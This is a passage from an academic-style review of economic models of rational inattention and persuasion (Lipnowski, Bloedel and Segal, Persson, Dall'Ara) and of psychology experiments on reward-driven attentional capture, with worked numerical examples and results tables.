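Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84 percent. Experience did not correct the problem in the sums task. Willingness to pay for either kind of help rose by only 3 cents per dollar in a second round, although some participants had received feedback on their first-round performance. In a field experiment with 1,373 people on an online coding course, participants also appeared to undervalue a planning tool, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out optimal choice.

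These people undervalued help with paying attention, which is different from failing to ignore a fact. The results still weaken the guarantee, because a receiver who misjudges their own attention may choose the wrong signals, or agree to hear things they would do better to avoid, even if they control what they process.

### When a message with no news changes the decision

Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, tested the effect of extra information more directly. Participants chose between a sum of money with a lottery attached and a bundle of three coins and three colored boxes. They had learned each item's cash value, so Conlon knew how much weight each item deserved. Even before he gave anyone extra information, participants responded most to changes in one item and 25 to 89 percent less to equal changes in the others.

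Some participants then received a message that gave the value of one item and included a warning that the computer had picked the item at random. Most of them already knew the value. A rationally inattentive receiver who already knew it would give the message no weight, since it reduces no uncertainty. But responsiveness to the item rose by 69 percent overall, and by 77 percent among those who already knew its value. Responsiveness to each of the other items fell by about 10 percent, and these losses added up to three-quarters of the gain.

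To win the lottery, a player had to roll five dice with a total of 12 or less, which happens about 10 percent of the time. Participants put their chances at 27 percent on average. The true odds were therefore bad news, yet telling participants the odds raised the share who chose the option with the lottery by 5.1 percentage points. A message that described the lottery without giving the odds raised it by 9.1 points. Conlon's explanation is that people who overlook an item tend to leave it out entirely when they add up an option's value, whereas a rationally inattentive person would count it at its expected value. On this account, both messages led people to count a lottery they had overlooked.

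A defender of rational inattention can partly explain the first result by saying that the message made one item take less effort to think about, which would draw attention away from the others if total capacity is limited. The lottery result is harder to explain this way, because the effort of paying attention, however large or small, does not make a prize more attractive to someone who has just learned that it is less likely than they thought.

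Neither result shows that the messages made anyone worse off. If people had been neglecting the lottery, a reminder could have improved their choices. But a sender could presumably use such messages to steer people toward any item, including one they already give too much weight.

### What a richer cost of attention can represent

Economists who use these models do not claim that people solve such problems in their heads. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe rational inattention as an "as-if" model that suits repeated decisions. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day learns where to look, but a driver who sees the car in front spin out of control probably won't pick out the most useful information in time. They add that forces outside any rational model often drive attention, which experiments on involuntary capture examine. By this standard, the model is a poor fit for an unfamiliar message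 from a persuasive stranger.

Lars Peter Hansen, Jianjun Miao and Hao Xing relaxed the assumption that receivers trust their own prior probabilities. Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Information Is Too Much?* (2025) reports that receivers who doubt their priors search more widely. Neth's modest listeners, by contrast, sometimes refuse information. Hansen's receivers differ from them because they still trust themselves to use what they find.

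Others have changed the cost function. Dean and Neligh fit their data best with costs that make similar states harder to tell apart and let accuracy rise more slowly with rewards. The general theory allows any signal to have any cost, even an infinite one, so it can also describe information that is hard to ignore. Suppose a loud headline appears in the two-state example, and keeping it out of mind costs 0.1. A receiver who gains nothing from the headline now nets 0.62 instead of 0.72. The headline hurts them because the cost function no longer allows free disposal.

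Distraction can also make the decision itself worse. A receiver with a fixed capacity of 0.328 nats can be right at most 88 percent of the time. If an irrelevant message uses up half of that capacity, their accuracy drops to about 78 percent.

But in this example, no cost function can push accuracy below 50 percent, the rate from guessing. The receiver still conditionalizes on whatever they process, so by Good's theorem that information cannot make their decision worse in expectation. The cost of attention can only reduce how much they learn or lower their net payoff from learning it.

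The listener who bets on horse A because it shares a champion's name draws the wrong conclusion. Not betting would be better, so the bet fails the first condition of Caplin and Dean's test, which is that the person could not do better by switching from one act to another. Dean and Neligh point out that this condition applies to any model in which people use their information optimally, however they got it. An experimenter who knows the true odds can therefore tell whether someone misused a fact or only found it hard to attend to.

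*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choices of any model in a broad class where people choose by utility plus random noise. If a rational inattention model fits one set of choices well, that is therefore weak evidence that people are managing their attention well.

A cost on signals also omits the effort of setting aside a belief one already holds. In Maćkowiak and colleagues' dynamic version, the receiver keeps every earlier signal and uses all of them correctly. A modeler could add a cost of forgetting, but would also have to specify what a person believes after trying to disregard a fact and only partly succeeding.

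## Models in which the sender shapes what the receiver attends to

In rational inattention models, the receiver chooses freely from the available information, but in practice someone else has usually decided what is available, how much of it there is and what comes first.

Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, treated this as a design problem. He observed that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. When he asked friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time spent reading it, the answers alarmed them, but they did not cancel. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes his rule that a computer or new department that handles information reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". For example, an assistant who reads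 200 emails and passes on five reduces that demand, whereas a monitoring system that adds a daily report while everyone still gets the 200 emails increases it.

Simon called for systems that filter information. Economists have since modeled how a filter should choose what to pass on, and what happens when its owner wants something other than good decisions by the receiver.

### A sender who wants the receiver to decide well

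Most of these models take the rationally inattentive receiver of the previous section and add a sender. The sender picks a signal, which is a rule for what message to send in each possible state. The receiver knows the rule and processes either the signal or a garbled version of it. The sender can therefore limit what the receiver learns but cannot make them learn anything.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, consider a sender who wants the receiver to make the best decision but does not count the cost of attention, like a teacher who cares about a student's marks but not the hours of study behind them. They prove that full disclosure is best for every decision problem if and only if there are two possible states, such as a drug that works or does not. With three or more states, there are always some decisions that the receiver will make better if the sender withholds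 part of the information, even though the receiver is free to ignore any of it.

With two states, a belief is a single probability, and the receiver can learn only which state is true. In the earlier two-state example, the receiver chose to be right 88 percent of the time. If the sender offers only a report that is right 80 percent of the time, that receiver will be right at most 80 percent of the time. With three states, the receiver also has to decide which distinctions are worth learning, so a sender who removes or blurs one distinction may lead the receiver to attend more to another.

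### An exam with three possible answers

In their 2022 paper, Lipnowski and colleagues work out how much information to withhold in an example about a teacher and a student taking an exam. The correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number from −1 to 1 and scores 4 minus the squared distance from the correct answer, so the best response is the average of the three values, weighted by the probability the student gives each one. For the effort of paying attention, the model subtracts κ times the sum of the squared changes that learning makes to these probabilities.

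The student finds it worth telling two messages apart if

(difference between the two responses)² ≥ κ × (squared distance between the two beliefs)

Suppose the three answers are equally likely and the teacher discloses everything. Telling "true" from "false" changes the response by 2, so the left side is 4. The squared distance between being sure of one and being sure of the other is 1² + 1² = 2, so the distinction is worth making if κ is at most 2. Telling "true" from "uncertain" takes just as much attention but changes the response by only 1, so it is worth making only if κ is at most ½. When κ is between ½ and 2, the student learns which way each answer leans but not which questions are uncertain. They always respond with ⅔ or −⅔ and lose 0.22 marks per question on average.

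At κ = 0.6, the teacher can do better by presenting about 7 percent of the true and false answers as uncertain. A student who gets the message "uncertain" now thinks there is an 88 percent chance that it is right and a 6 percent chance of each alternative. They still respond with 0, but the squared distance between their belief and being sure of "true" falls from 2 to 1.67. Since 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, the student is now just willing to keep the uncertain questions separate, and by assumption does so. They lose marks only on the questions that the teacher has moved, an average of 0.045 across all questions. The label does not deceive the student, because they know how often the teacher does this and so know that the questions labeled "uncertain" are only mostly uncertain.

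Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying. As attention takes more effort, the teacher has to move more answers into the uncertain group, and the student loses a full mark on each one. Eventually the teacher does better to exaggerate, which means reporting an uncertain answer as true or false. The student's mistakes are then smaller but more frequent. The table applies the paper's formulas to three equally likely answers. Total loss means marks lost plus the effort of attention.

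| κ | Teacher's best policy | Marks lost, full disclosure | Marks lost, best policy | Total loss, full disclosure | Total loss, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Disclose everything | 0 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0.6 | Call 7% of true and false answers uncertain | 0.222 | 0.045 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| 1.0 | Say which answers are true and group the rest together | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
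| 1.8 | Call uncertain answers false 79% of the time and true 21% | 0.222 | 0.205 | 0.622 | 0.667 |
| 2.2 | Anything, since the student ignores it | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the three middle rows, withholding information improves the student's marks but leaves the student worse off once the effort of attending is included. This agrees with the earlier guarantee that withholding part of a signal never raises the receiver's net payoff. The teacher raises marks by inducing the student to work harder than they would have chosen to.

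Whether that is kind depends on whether the student's own view of the effort deserves respect. If the student has weighed the effort against the marks correctly, the teacher makes them worse off. These models assume that receivers weigh the two correctly, but real students may well overestimate the effort or undervalue what they will later do with the marks.

The same idea applies to courts. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Benjamin Lester, Nicola Persico and Ludo Visschers, in which examining evidence takes effort and a jury chooses which pieces to examine. In some of their examples, a judge who excludes evidence reduces the number of sentencing errors, even though no juror misuses the evidence.

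### What a benevolent filter depends on

A benevolent sender gains nothing by withholding information if the receiver has a fixed amount of attention and using it takes no effort. Bloedel and Segal (2019) argue in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that the receiver "has free disposal of information", so the sender should offer as much information as possible to choose from. The receiver will devote all their attention to whatever improves the decision most, which is also what the sender wants. In the exam, the teacher and student disagree only because the student would rather save effort than earn a few more marks.

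The argument fails if discarding information uses up some of the receiver's limited attention. Even a sender who shares the receiver's aims should then leave out irrelevant messages. Simon's filter is easiest to justify for such receivers, but the models exclude them.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, also model attention differently. Their receiver must spend effort to work out which message the sender sent, and a message that contains random noise takes more effort to follow. The effort of Lipnowski's student depends only on what they learn about the answers. When Bloedel and Segal's receiver chooses between two acts, such as buying a product or not, a benevolent sender does best by giving full details when little is at stake and sending the same message when the stakes are medium or high. A product that is somewhat worth buying and one that is extremely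 worth buying then both come with a plain recommendation. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, explains that this makes the receiver attend more closely to the medium cases and make better decisions overall. Recommendations alone would not work as well, because the receiver would sometimes ignore them.

All these policies require the sender to commit to a rule. Once the exam student reads every label carefully, the teacher would gain by labeling each answer correctly. A student who expects this will stop bothering with the uncertain questions, and the benefit disappears. Bloedel and Segal find a similar problem with the recommendations. A benevolent sender who has not committed to a rule will exaggerate how much is at stake to get attention. The receiver allows for this, so the sender can convey at most which of the two acts is better.

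### Senders who want a particular decision

A seller who earns the same from every sale wants the buyer to buy even if the product is bad. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion shows how such a seller can profit from a truthful rule for recommending products when attention is free. Suppose 30 products in 100 are good, and a good product is worth 1 to the buyer while a bad one is worth −1. A buyer with no other information will not buy. The seller announces that it will recommend all 30 good products and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A recommended product then has an even chance of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to accept it. The seller makes 60 sales, and the buyer gains nothing on average from the recommendations.

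Suppose the effort of reading the recommendations lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.05 per product. The buyer will not read recommendations that are worth nothing to them. The recommendations must be worth at least 5 per 100 products, so the seller can include at most 25 bad ones, and sales fall to 55. When attention takes a little effort, a self-interested sender can therefore become more informative, as Bloedel and Segal also find. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, proves a version of this result for a sender who does not know how much effort attention takes for a particular receiver, or how good the receiver's alternative is.

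In Dall'Ara's model, the receiver chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes them more likely to take in the message. They accept the sender's offer if they expect its quality, which lies between 0 and 1, to exceed the value of their alternative. If the values of people's alternatives cluster around one typical level, the sender does best to report the exact quality of offers below some threshold and send the same message for all offers above it.

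A sender can make merely good offers more appealing by describing them and excellent ones with the same accurate but vague message, such as "above 0.6". Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so that an offer above 0.6 averages 0.8. A receiver whose alternative is worth 0.7 accepts everything above 0.6, including the offers between 0.6 and 0.7 that they should turn down. A receiver whose alternative is worth 0.9 accepts nothing, and misses the offers above 0.9.

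In another version, the sender values the receiver's attention for its own sake, as a media company with advertisers might. The best policy may then split the high states into two groups and send a different message for each. This lets the sender control how many receivers pay attention separately from what they do afterward.

Detail can also help a seller. Bloedel and Segal find that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may provide a lot of information about the cases where the two prefer different acts. Bloedel's example is an online retailer that uses such detail to distract shoppers into buying low-quality products. The choice formula from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all products are worth 1 to the buyer, a quarter are worth −0.1 and a quarter are worth −1.9, and each nat of attention costs 0.5.

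| What the seller reveals | Good products bought | Bad products bought | All products bought | Buyer's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Exact value | 92% | 30% | 61% | 0.27 |

With only two categories, a bad product is worth −1 on average, so the buyer takes some care to avoid it. When the seller gives exact values, the buyer sees little reason to distinguish a product worth −0.1 from one worth buying, and buys it 56 percent of the time. The buyer makes more mistakes, but most are small, and their net payoff goes up. The seller gains 11 sales per 100 products. Both sides benefit, so the number of wrong purchases is a poor measure of the harm a sender causes.

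### Flooding the reader and complicating the product

Exact values are at least relevant to the purchase, whereas *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) studies sellers who supply information that is true but mostly irrelevant. In the model, the probability that communication succeeds rises with the seller's effort to explain and the buyer's effort to listen. Attention the buyer gives to one message leaves less for the others. Unlike the exam student, the buyer must spend effort to find out which messages are worth their time.

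Whether a seller wants attention depends on what the buyer would do without it. Suppose a buyer gains $10 from a product if it suits them and loses $10 if it doesn't. A buyer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance it will suit them won't buy it unless they learn more, so the seller wants them to look closely. At 80 percent, the buyer will buy it anyway, and the seller can only lose the sale if they look more closely.

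The seller of the 80 percent product would prefer not to mention its possible flaw. Persson shows that if a law requires disclosure, the seller will surround the required facts with irrelevant ones. Suppose one clause in a contract reveals whether the product suits the buyer, who has time to read four clauses. If the contract has only four, the buyer finds the important one, buys only if the product suits them, and can expect to make $8. If the seller adds 36 accurate clauses about other matters, and the headings don't show which one counts, the buyer has a one in ten chance of finding it. Their expected gain falls to $6.20, compared with $6 if the law had required nothing. The extra clauses remove most of the law's benefit, and a buyer who dislikes reading might not read the contract at all.

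Persson argues that a seller who is required to disclose clearly and simply can respond by complicating the product itself, dividing the same total value to the buyer among more components. For example, a buyer who would be put off by a single annual fee of $120 might accept twelve fees of $10, each described in plain language, because she has time to understand only three of them and so learns about only $30 of the cost. A rule about how sellers communicate can't prevent this, so Persson suggests that governments may have to regulate the design of products.

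In *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025), a firm chooses how hard its information is to process. In some cases it encourages partial learning, which sustains sales but leads to mistakes. The firm gains from making its information harder to process when its product already looks attractive, and from making it easier to process when the product looks doubtful. Suppose a rationally inattentive buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a bad one, and is initially 60 percent confident that the product is good. At an attention cost of 0.5 per nat, the buyer purchases 63 percent of the time. At a cost of 1, this rises to 72 percent, and above about 2.5 the buyer always purchases without looking. If the buyer is initially 40 percent confident, the same increases in cost lower sales from 37 percent to 28 percent and then to zero.

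### Competing senders

Competition could help the receiver, since a sender who withholds information may lose out to one who does not. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, test this idea in a model of two firms whose products are each either good or bad. The receiver can examine one product and then, if they wish, the other, before choosing one. Their motivating example is drug companies that market to doctors. The companies may not falsify facts, but they choose what to publish and what to emphasize. Doctors cannot check it all. Jain and Whitmeyer cite an estimate that skimming one month's published research relevant to general practice would take 600 hours.

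They find that if attention is costly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms provide as much information as the receiver would choose to learn if the receiver controlled the supply. The receiver then wants to learn about only one product, because strong evidence that A is bad is also a reason to choose B without examining it. If the firm that the receiver visits first withholds information, the receiver can get what they need from its rival and choose as well as before, so the firm gains nothing by withholding it.

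This protection disappears when paying attention takes little or no effort, because the receiver then wants a lot of information about both products, and a firm can gain by withholding some of it. Dong Wei showed in a related model that a sender with no rival also restricts what the receiver learns. Jain and Whitmeyer's result also requires that neither product looks much better than the other at the outset, and that the receiver has no very attractive third option.

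Even where the protection holds, it ensures only that the receiver gets as much information as they want, which may be little. Suppose each product has an even chance of being good and attention costs 2 times the squared change in belief. The receiver does best by learning enough about one product to move the probability that it is good from 50 percent to either 62.5 or 37.5 percent. They then end up with a good product about 56 percent of the time. Full knowledge of either product would raise this to 75 percent, but the added attention would cost more than the improvement is worth.

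Persson is more pessimistic about competition. As it becomes cheaper to approach a buyer, the buyer at first benefits from more options. Then sellers with less attractive offers also find it profitable to enter, and the buyer has to spend more effort sorting through them. Eventually sorting is no longer worthwhile, and the buyer picks offers to consider at random. Each seller's decision to enter is reasonable, but together these decisions leave the buyer worse off than with fewer sellers.

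The two papers differ in what the receiver can do without effort. Jain and Whitmeyer's receiver knows there are two firms and can ignore any part of what they offer without effort. Persson's buyer has to look at an offer to know whether it deserves attention. A person with two drug brochures on the desk is closer to Jain and Whitmeyer's receiver, while someone with a full inbox is closer to Persson's buyer.

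### Three powers of a more capable sender

A sender who knows more than the receiver, works faster or understands people better can choose what information is available, predict how the receiver will respond, and set the volume and order of what arrives.

In all the models, the sender chooses what is available to the receiver. The exam teacher and Dall'Ara's sender have no other means of influence, yet they can change what the receiver does without making a false statement.

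The models cover prediction only in part. Most of their senders know the receiver's aims, starting beliefs and attention costs. Dall'Ara's sender knows only how alternatives and attention costs vary across the population, and Dall'Ara proves that letting each receiver choose from a menu of signals is no better for this sender than using a single signal for everyone. But a sender who already knows a particular receiver's situation can tailor the signal to it. In the earlier example, the receiver whose alternative is worth 0.7 accepted 40 percent of offers under the common threshold of 0.6, and would accept 30 percent with full information. A sender who knows the value is 0.7 can lower the threshold to 0.4. Offers above 0.4 average exactly 0.7, which is just enough for the receiver to accept them, so the receiver accepts 60 percent of all offers and gains nothing on average. If attention is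 costly, the sender has to leave the receiver some benefit, or the receiver will stop attending to the signal.

The receivers in these models update correctly and can disregard anything without effort, so a seller can deprive a buyer of the benefits of information but cannot leave them worse off, on average, than if they had heard nothing. The models do not include a sender who can foresee a fallible receiver's errors, and such a sender can leave the receiver worse off. In the horse race, acting on an irrelevant remark cost the listener an expected 50 cents. Suppose a bookmaker has ten such remarks, and the listener would certainly ignore nine of them but has a 40 percent chance of acting on the tenth. A remark chosen at random costs the listener 2 cents on average, while a bookmaker who can predict the response would choose the tenth, which costs the listener 20 cents on average.

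The volume of information matters in Persson's model because the buyer has to look before discarding anything, but not in Lipnowski's, where the student can skip any amount of irrelevant material without effort. In *Attention Please!*, Gossner, Steiner and Stewart (2018) consider a person who learns about several items in turn before choosing one. They find that, under natural assumptions about how the person decides, forcing attention toward an item makes the person more likely to choose it. Position alone can also matter. If a shopper takes the first acceptable product they come to, and two products each independently have an even chance of being acceptable, the shopper buys the first 50 percent of the time and the second 25 percent.

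A sender can also use each of these powers for the receiver's benefit. Simon's assistant chooses what to pass on, and a good doctor gives the decisive fact first and the rest later. Predicting how the receiver will respond may help most when the receiver is prone to error. A listener who muddles half of all weather reports loses 50 cents on average by hearing one. A friend who foresees this can withhold the forecast and say "back horse A", which is worth 25 cents to a listener who follows the advice. The receiver may find it hard to tell such a friend from a seller, because Bloedel and Segal's benevolent sender and Dall'Ara's self-interested one can both give good and excellent offers the same recommendation.

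## Attention experiments: looking at things against one's own interest

Receivers in the economic models attend only to what they choose, but a driver trying to watch the road may glance at a flashing billboard without choosing to. Anderson (2021) uses this example to illustrate involuntary attention capture, in which something draws a person's attention even though they are trying not to attend to it. Psychologists study capture with simple displays so that they know what a person is trying to look at and can penalize looking elsewhere.

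### How to detect a captured glance

Attention is goal-driven when it follows what a person is looking for, as when a shopper scans a shelf for one brand. It is stimulus-driven when something in the surroundings draws it, usually because it is bright, sudden or otherwise conspicuous. Anderson adds that past experience also influences attention, such as which things have brought rewards before.

Some visual search tasks include a conspicuous stimulus that people would do best to ignore. *Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* describes a common version, which the psychologist Jan Theeuwes developed. People look for a green circle among green squares and report the direction of a line inside the circle. On half of the trials, one of the squares is red. The red square is never the target, but people take longer to answer when it is there.

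The delay suggests that attention went to the red square first. It could also mean that people needed more time to sort out a more varied display. Eye tracking gives more direct evidence because it records whether a person looked at the distractor (an item that might divert them) before the target, but it misses cases in which someone attends to an item without moving their eyes.

### Losing money by looking

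In *When goals conflict with values*, Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues (2015) tested whether people still look at a distractor when looking costs them money. Participants had to move their eyes quickly to a diamond in a display of circles. One circle was red or blue, and every other shape was gray. For some participants, red meant that a fast response would earn 10 cents and blue meant 1 cent, and for others the colors were reversed. If the eye tracker detected a glance at the colored circle before the diamond, the computer cancelled the reward.

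The color was accurate information about how much was at stake, but it could not improve anyone's decision, because the best response to either color was to look straight at the diamond. Participants still looked at the 10-cent color more often than the 1-cent color, and so lost more of the larger rewards. The experimenters had swapped the colors between participants, so the appearance of red or blue cannot explain the difference.

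Pearson and Le Pelley (2020), in *Learning to avoid looking*, repeated the task with 98 students to find out whether the penalty had any effect. Half lost the reward whenever they looked at the colored circle. Each of the others was paired with a student from the first half and saw the same displays and lost the same rewards as that student, no matter where they themselves looked. The table shows the share of trials on which students looked at the colored circle.

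| Effect of looking | 10-cent color | 1-cent color |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the reward | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| None | 16.4% | 10.0% |

Students who were penalized for looking were still drawn more to the color that signaled a larger reward, but the gap between the colors was about half as wide as in the other group. Pearson and Le Pelley conclude that two kinds of learning compete. Learning that a color signals a large reward draws people's eyes to it, while learning that looking at it is penalized holds them back. The penalty seems to take longer to learn, since people encounter it only on trials when they look. The evidence for this restraint is fairly weak, because the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they looked at the 10-cent color until the second half of the experiment.

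Both groups also looked at colored circles of either kind more often than at a gray circle chosen for comparison on trials without a colored one. This comparison accounts for stray eye movements and tracking errors. The students who lost money by looking would therefore probably have earned more if every circle had been gray, which makes the color a small example of harmful true information.

The effect was very small, however. Each student saw the 10-cent color 200 times, so an extra 2.9 looks per hundred trials cost them at most about 58 cents, while the average student won about 21 Australian dollars. The average gap was also much smaller than the variation between students, so many of them probably showed no such bias.

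### Whether a warning helps

People can keep looking at something even when they know that looking will lose them a reward. In *Cognitive control and counterproductive oculomotor capture by reward-related stimuli*, Pearson, Donkin and colleagues (2015) told participants beforehand that looking at the distractor would cancel the reward. Participants still looked more at distractors that signaled larger rewards. In a second experiment, the researchers found no evidence that people who had received this warning did any better than people who had not.

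These participants knew exactly which item to ignore and why, which a bounded decision maker often does not, but they still showed the bias. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the capture is automatic. Pearson and Le Pelley later suggested another explanation: people who lose a reward each time they look may already be trying as hard as they can to avoid looking, so a warning would not help.

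Watson, Pearson and colleagues (2019), in *Capture and Control*, found support for this second reading. Distractors signaling high rewards drew the eyes more when participants also had to hold a lot in memory. People therefore seem to use effort to resist some of the capture, and to have less effort available when they are busy.

### Colors that used to pay

In the experiments so far, the color still predicted a reward. *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) builds on the same researchers' earlier finding that a color can keep drawing attention after it stops predicting a reward. In that earlier experiment, people first searched for red or green circles, and one color usually earned them more than the other. They then searched for an odd shape, for no reward, and the experimenters told them that color no longer mattered. Every shape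 had a different color, so none stood out by color, but a distractor in the color that had earned more still drew attention.

In the later experiment, the distractor did stand out, and it slowed people more if its color had earned them a large reward rather than a small one. This difference took several hundred trials to disappear, so people stopped responding to the old reward only after a lot of practice.

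Participants who had searched for those colors during training might have kept doing so out of habit, whatever the colors paid. Le Pelley's design addresses this objection because looking at the colored circle was never part of the task. In *Oculomotor capture by stimuli that signal the availability of reward*, Failing, Nissens and colleagues (2015) also tested whether the effect depended on the colored items being conspicuous. They made the items inconspicuous, and those that signaled a reward still drew the eyes. In their review *Selection history*, Failing and Theeuwes note that the earliest eye movements were especially prone to this, which suggests that it happens before people have had much chance to apply their goals. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, lists the role of reward among the topics still under debate.

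Capture may also be related to people's choices. Camara, Manohar and Husain (2013), in *Past rewards capture spatial attention and action choices*, found that distractors drew more glances when they appeared in places that had earlier brought a reward, even though looking there now brought a punishment. The people most easily distracted in this way were also more likely to pick those places when free to choose. This correlation does not show that the glances caused the choices, since they could both come from a stronger memory of the reward.

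### When people can resist

Some researchers dispute that conspicuous things capture attention regardless of a person's goals. In 1992, Charles Folk and colleagues argued that whether an item captures attention depends on what the person is looking for, a claim that *Investigating attentional control sets* summarizes. On this view, a red cue distracts someone searching for something red, but a person searching for a different feature can pass over it. The red square in Theeuwes's task may then slow people down because it is an odd one out, which is what they are looking for.

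Nicholas Gaspelin and Steven Luck took a position in between. They argued that a conspicuous item always produces a signal that competes for attention, but that people can suppress the signal before their attention moves. The evidence for suppression comes from experiments in which people attend to the conspicuous item less than to the ordinary items around it. If they had only failed to notice it, we would expect them to attend to it about as much as to the others.

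In 2021, Luck and several of his rivals published a joint paper on where their views had converged and where they still differed. Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, accepts that people can avoid capture when the target is hard to find, but explains this without suppression. He argues that people who have to inspect a display a few items at a time narrow their attention and never register the conspicuous distractor outside it. Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023), in *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, reply that people in many of these experiments took in enough detail across the display to be guided toward the target's shape, and that with attention that wide they should also have registered the distractor.

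Lien and Ruthruff (2023), in *Shattering the Attentional Window*, side with neither explanation. They point out that an oddly colored item can fail to capture attention in an easy search, while an item that suddenly appears can capture it in a hard one. They think the most important factor is whether a person is searching for something specific or for anything unusual. Someone looking for a diamond shape is less easily distracted than someone looking for whatever stands out.

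Even a specific goal may not stop people from looking at an item they associate with a large reward. Pearson, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Overt attentional capture by reward-related stimuli overcomes inhibitory suppression*, used a search task in which people can normally suppress conspicuous distractors. Participants suppressed distractors that signaled a small reward, but those that signaled a large one still drew their eyes, to their disadvantage.

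Other experiments are more encouraging. Anderson and Kim found that people can sometimes suppress a color they used to search for, and that its presence then helps them find the new target. Mahlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Distractor Information Reduces Reward-Related Attentional Capture*, found that people resist a rewarding distractor better if they know about it in advance. Vogt and colleagues (2025) report that people pay less early attention to a temptation once they recognize that it conflicts with a goal they care about, for example, when they come to see social media as an obstacle to their work.

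These results suggest that people can prepare to ignore something, at least if they know what is coming. A person who hears from a sender often doesn't know what is coming, because the sender decides.

### From colored shapes to facts

Looking at a colored circle differs from learning a fact, and this limits what visual search experiments can establish. A student who glanced at the red circle did not come to believe anything false or misjudge how to earn the reward. The student lost money because the experimenters had made a single glance costly.

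Pearson and Le Pelley's experiment also left no time to recover from a mistake, because a response slower than 600 milliseconds earned nothing. Someone reading a contract can glance at an irrelevant clause and return to the important one a moment later, losing almost nothing. Capture experiments support the claim that people do not fully control where they look, but they do not test whether an unwanted fact stays on a person's mind for an afternoon or changes a judgment that the person has plenty of time to make.

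Experiments in economics come closer to these questions because participants read information, have time to think about it and are paid according to the quality of their choices.

### Options nobody can choose

Online stores often list sold-out items and specifications that make no difference to a particular buyer. If people have free disposal of information, the extra information should do no harm, and nobody should pay to remove it. *The relevance of irrelevant information* (Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay, 2021) tested both predictions with unavailable options and irrelevant attributes, and neither held. A university news release, *Irrelevant Information Interferes With Making Decisions, New Research Reveals* (Gallagher, 2020), reports that such information interfered with people's decisions and that they were willing to pay to see less of it.

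Shoppers could pay for a clean page for several reasons. Suppose the best option on a page is worth $10 and the next best is worth $6, and that clutter makes a shopper 10 percentage points more likely to pick the wrong one. A clean page would save the shopper 40 cents on average. A shopper who would pay a dollar for it must also value the time and effort it saves, or dislike the clutter. Gallagher quotes the researchers as calling the general tendency a "preference for simplicity", which may include all of these reasons.

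Willingness to pay therefore does not measure how much worse people's decisions become, but it does show that people would rather not receive the information than receive it and disregard it. Chadd advises people who design choices to let consumers decide what is irrelevant and to "give them the option not to see it". This is blinding that the receiver controls, and it works only if people can tell in advance what they would rather not see.

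### Useless information that looks useful

In other experiments people did ignore irrelevant information. Spektor and Seidler (2022), in *Violations of economic rationality due to irrelevant information during learning*, studied people who learned about several options by trying them out. After each choice in this kind of task, a person sees what the chosen option paid and may also see an outcome for an option they did not choose.

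That extra outcome may be what the other option would have paid this time, which is new information that helps the person judge that option. It may be something that option paid in the past, which adds no new information. Or it may belong to an option the person could not have chosen.

Earlier research found that the outcomes of options people passed over can change their preferences, an effect Spektor and Seidler call accentuation. In their two experiments, past outcomes that contained no relevant information had the same effect as new ones. But people ignored outcomes from options they could not have chosen, which suggests that the effect does not come simply from seeing extra numbers on the screen.

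Spektor and Seidler tested whether an outcome changed people's preferences, while Chadd and colleagues, whose participants had trouble with unavailable options, measured how well people chose from a display and what they would pay to simplify it. This difference could explain why the results seem to conflict. A shopper may be able to keep a sold-out laptop from affecting their opinion of the others and still find it tiresome to skip past.

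Spektor and Seidler's participants were misled by information about the options they were considering, which looked like something they should use. The most obviously useless information did the least damage. A sender who wanted to mislead people with true statements would therefore do better to repeat old facts about their options than to mention something plainly unrelated.

### Reminders that shift the weights

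Conlon's experiment comes closest to testing whether people can ignore a fact they know is useless. Redundant messages about an item's value, typically reminders like "12 pennies add 12 cents", changed people's choices. Participants were warned that the computer picked the topics at random, and they had to correctly answer a question showing they understood this before they could start.

When people got a message about an item, adding 10 cents to its value made them 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose the bundle of coins and colored boxes. The increase would have been about 13 points for someone who always picked the option worth more, so the message brought the weight people gave the item close to the correct level.

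Messages had a larger effect on the colored boxes than on the coins, probably because people had given the boxes less attention to begin with. Ten cents in boxes was always worth exactly 10 cents in coins, but people's choices implied that it was worth about 3 cents after messages about a coin and almost 15 cents after messages about a box.

Each participant made 80 choices, and Conlon changed the messages partway through to see how long the effect lasted. The table shows how much an extra 10 cents in the first item raised the chance of choosing the bundle during choices 41 to 60.

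| Message in choices 21–40 | Message in choices 41–60 | Effect of 10 extra cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.4 points |
| About the first item | None | 11.9 points |
| About the first item | About the first item | 12.2 points |
| About the first item | About another item | 6.7 points |

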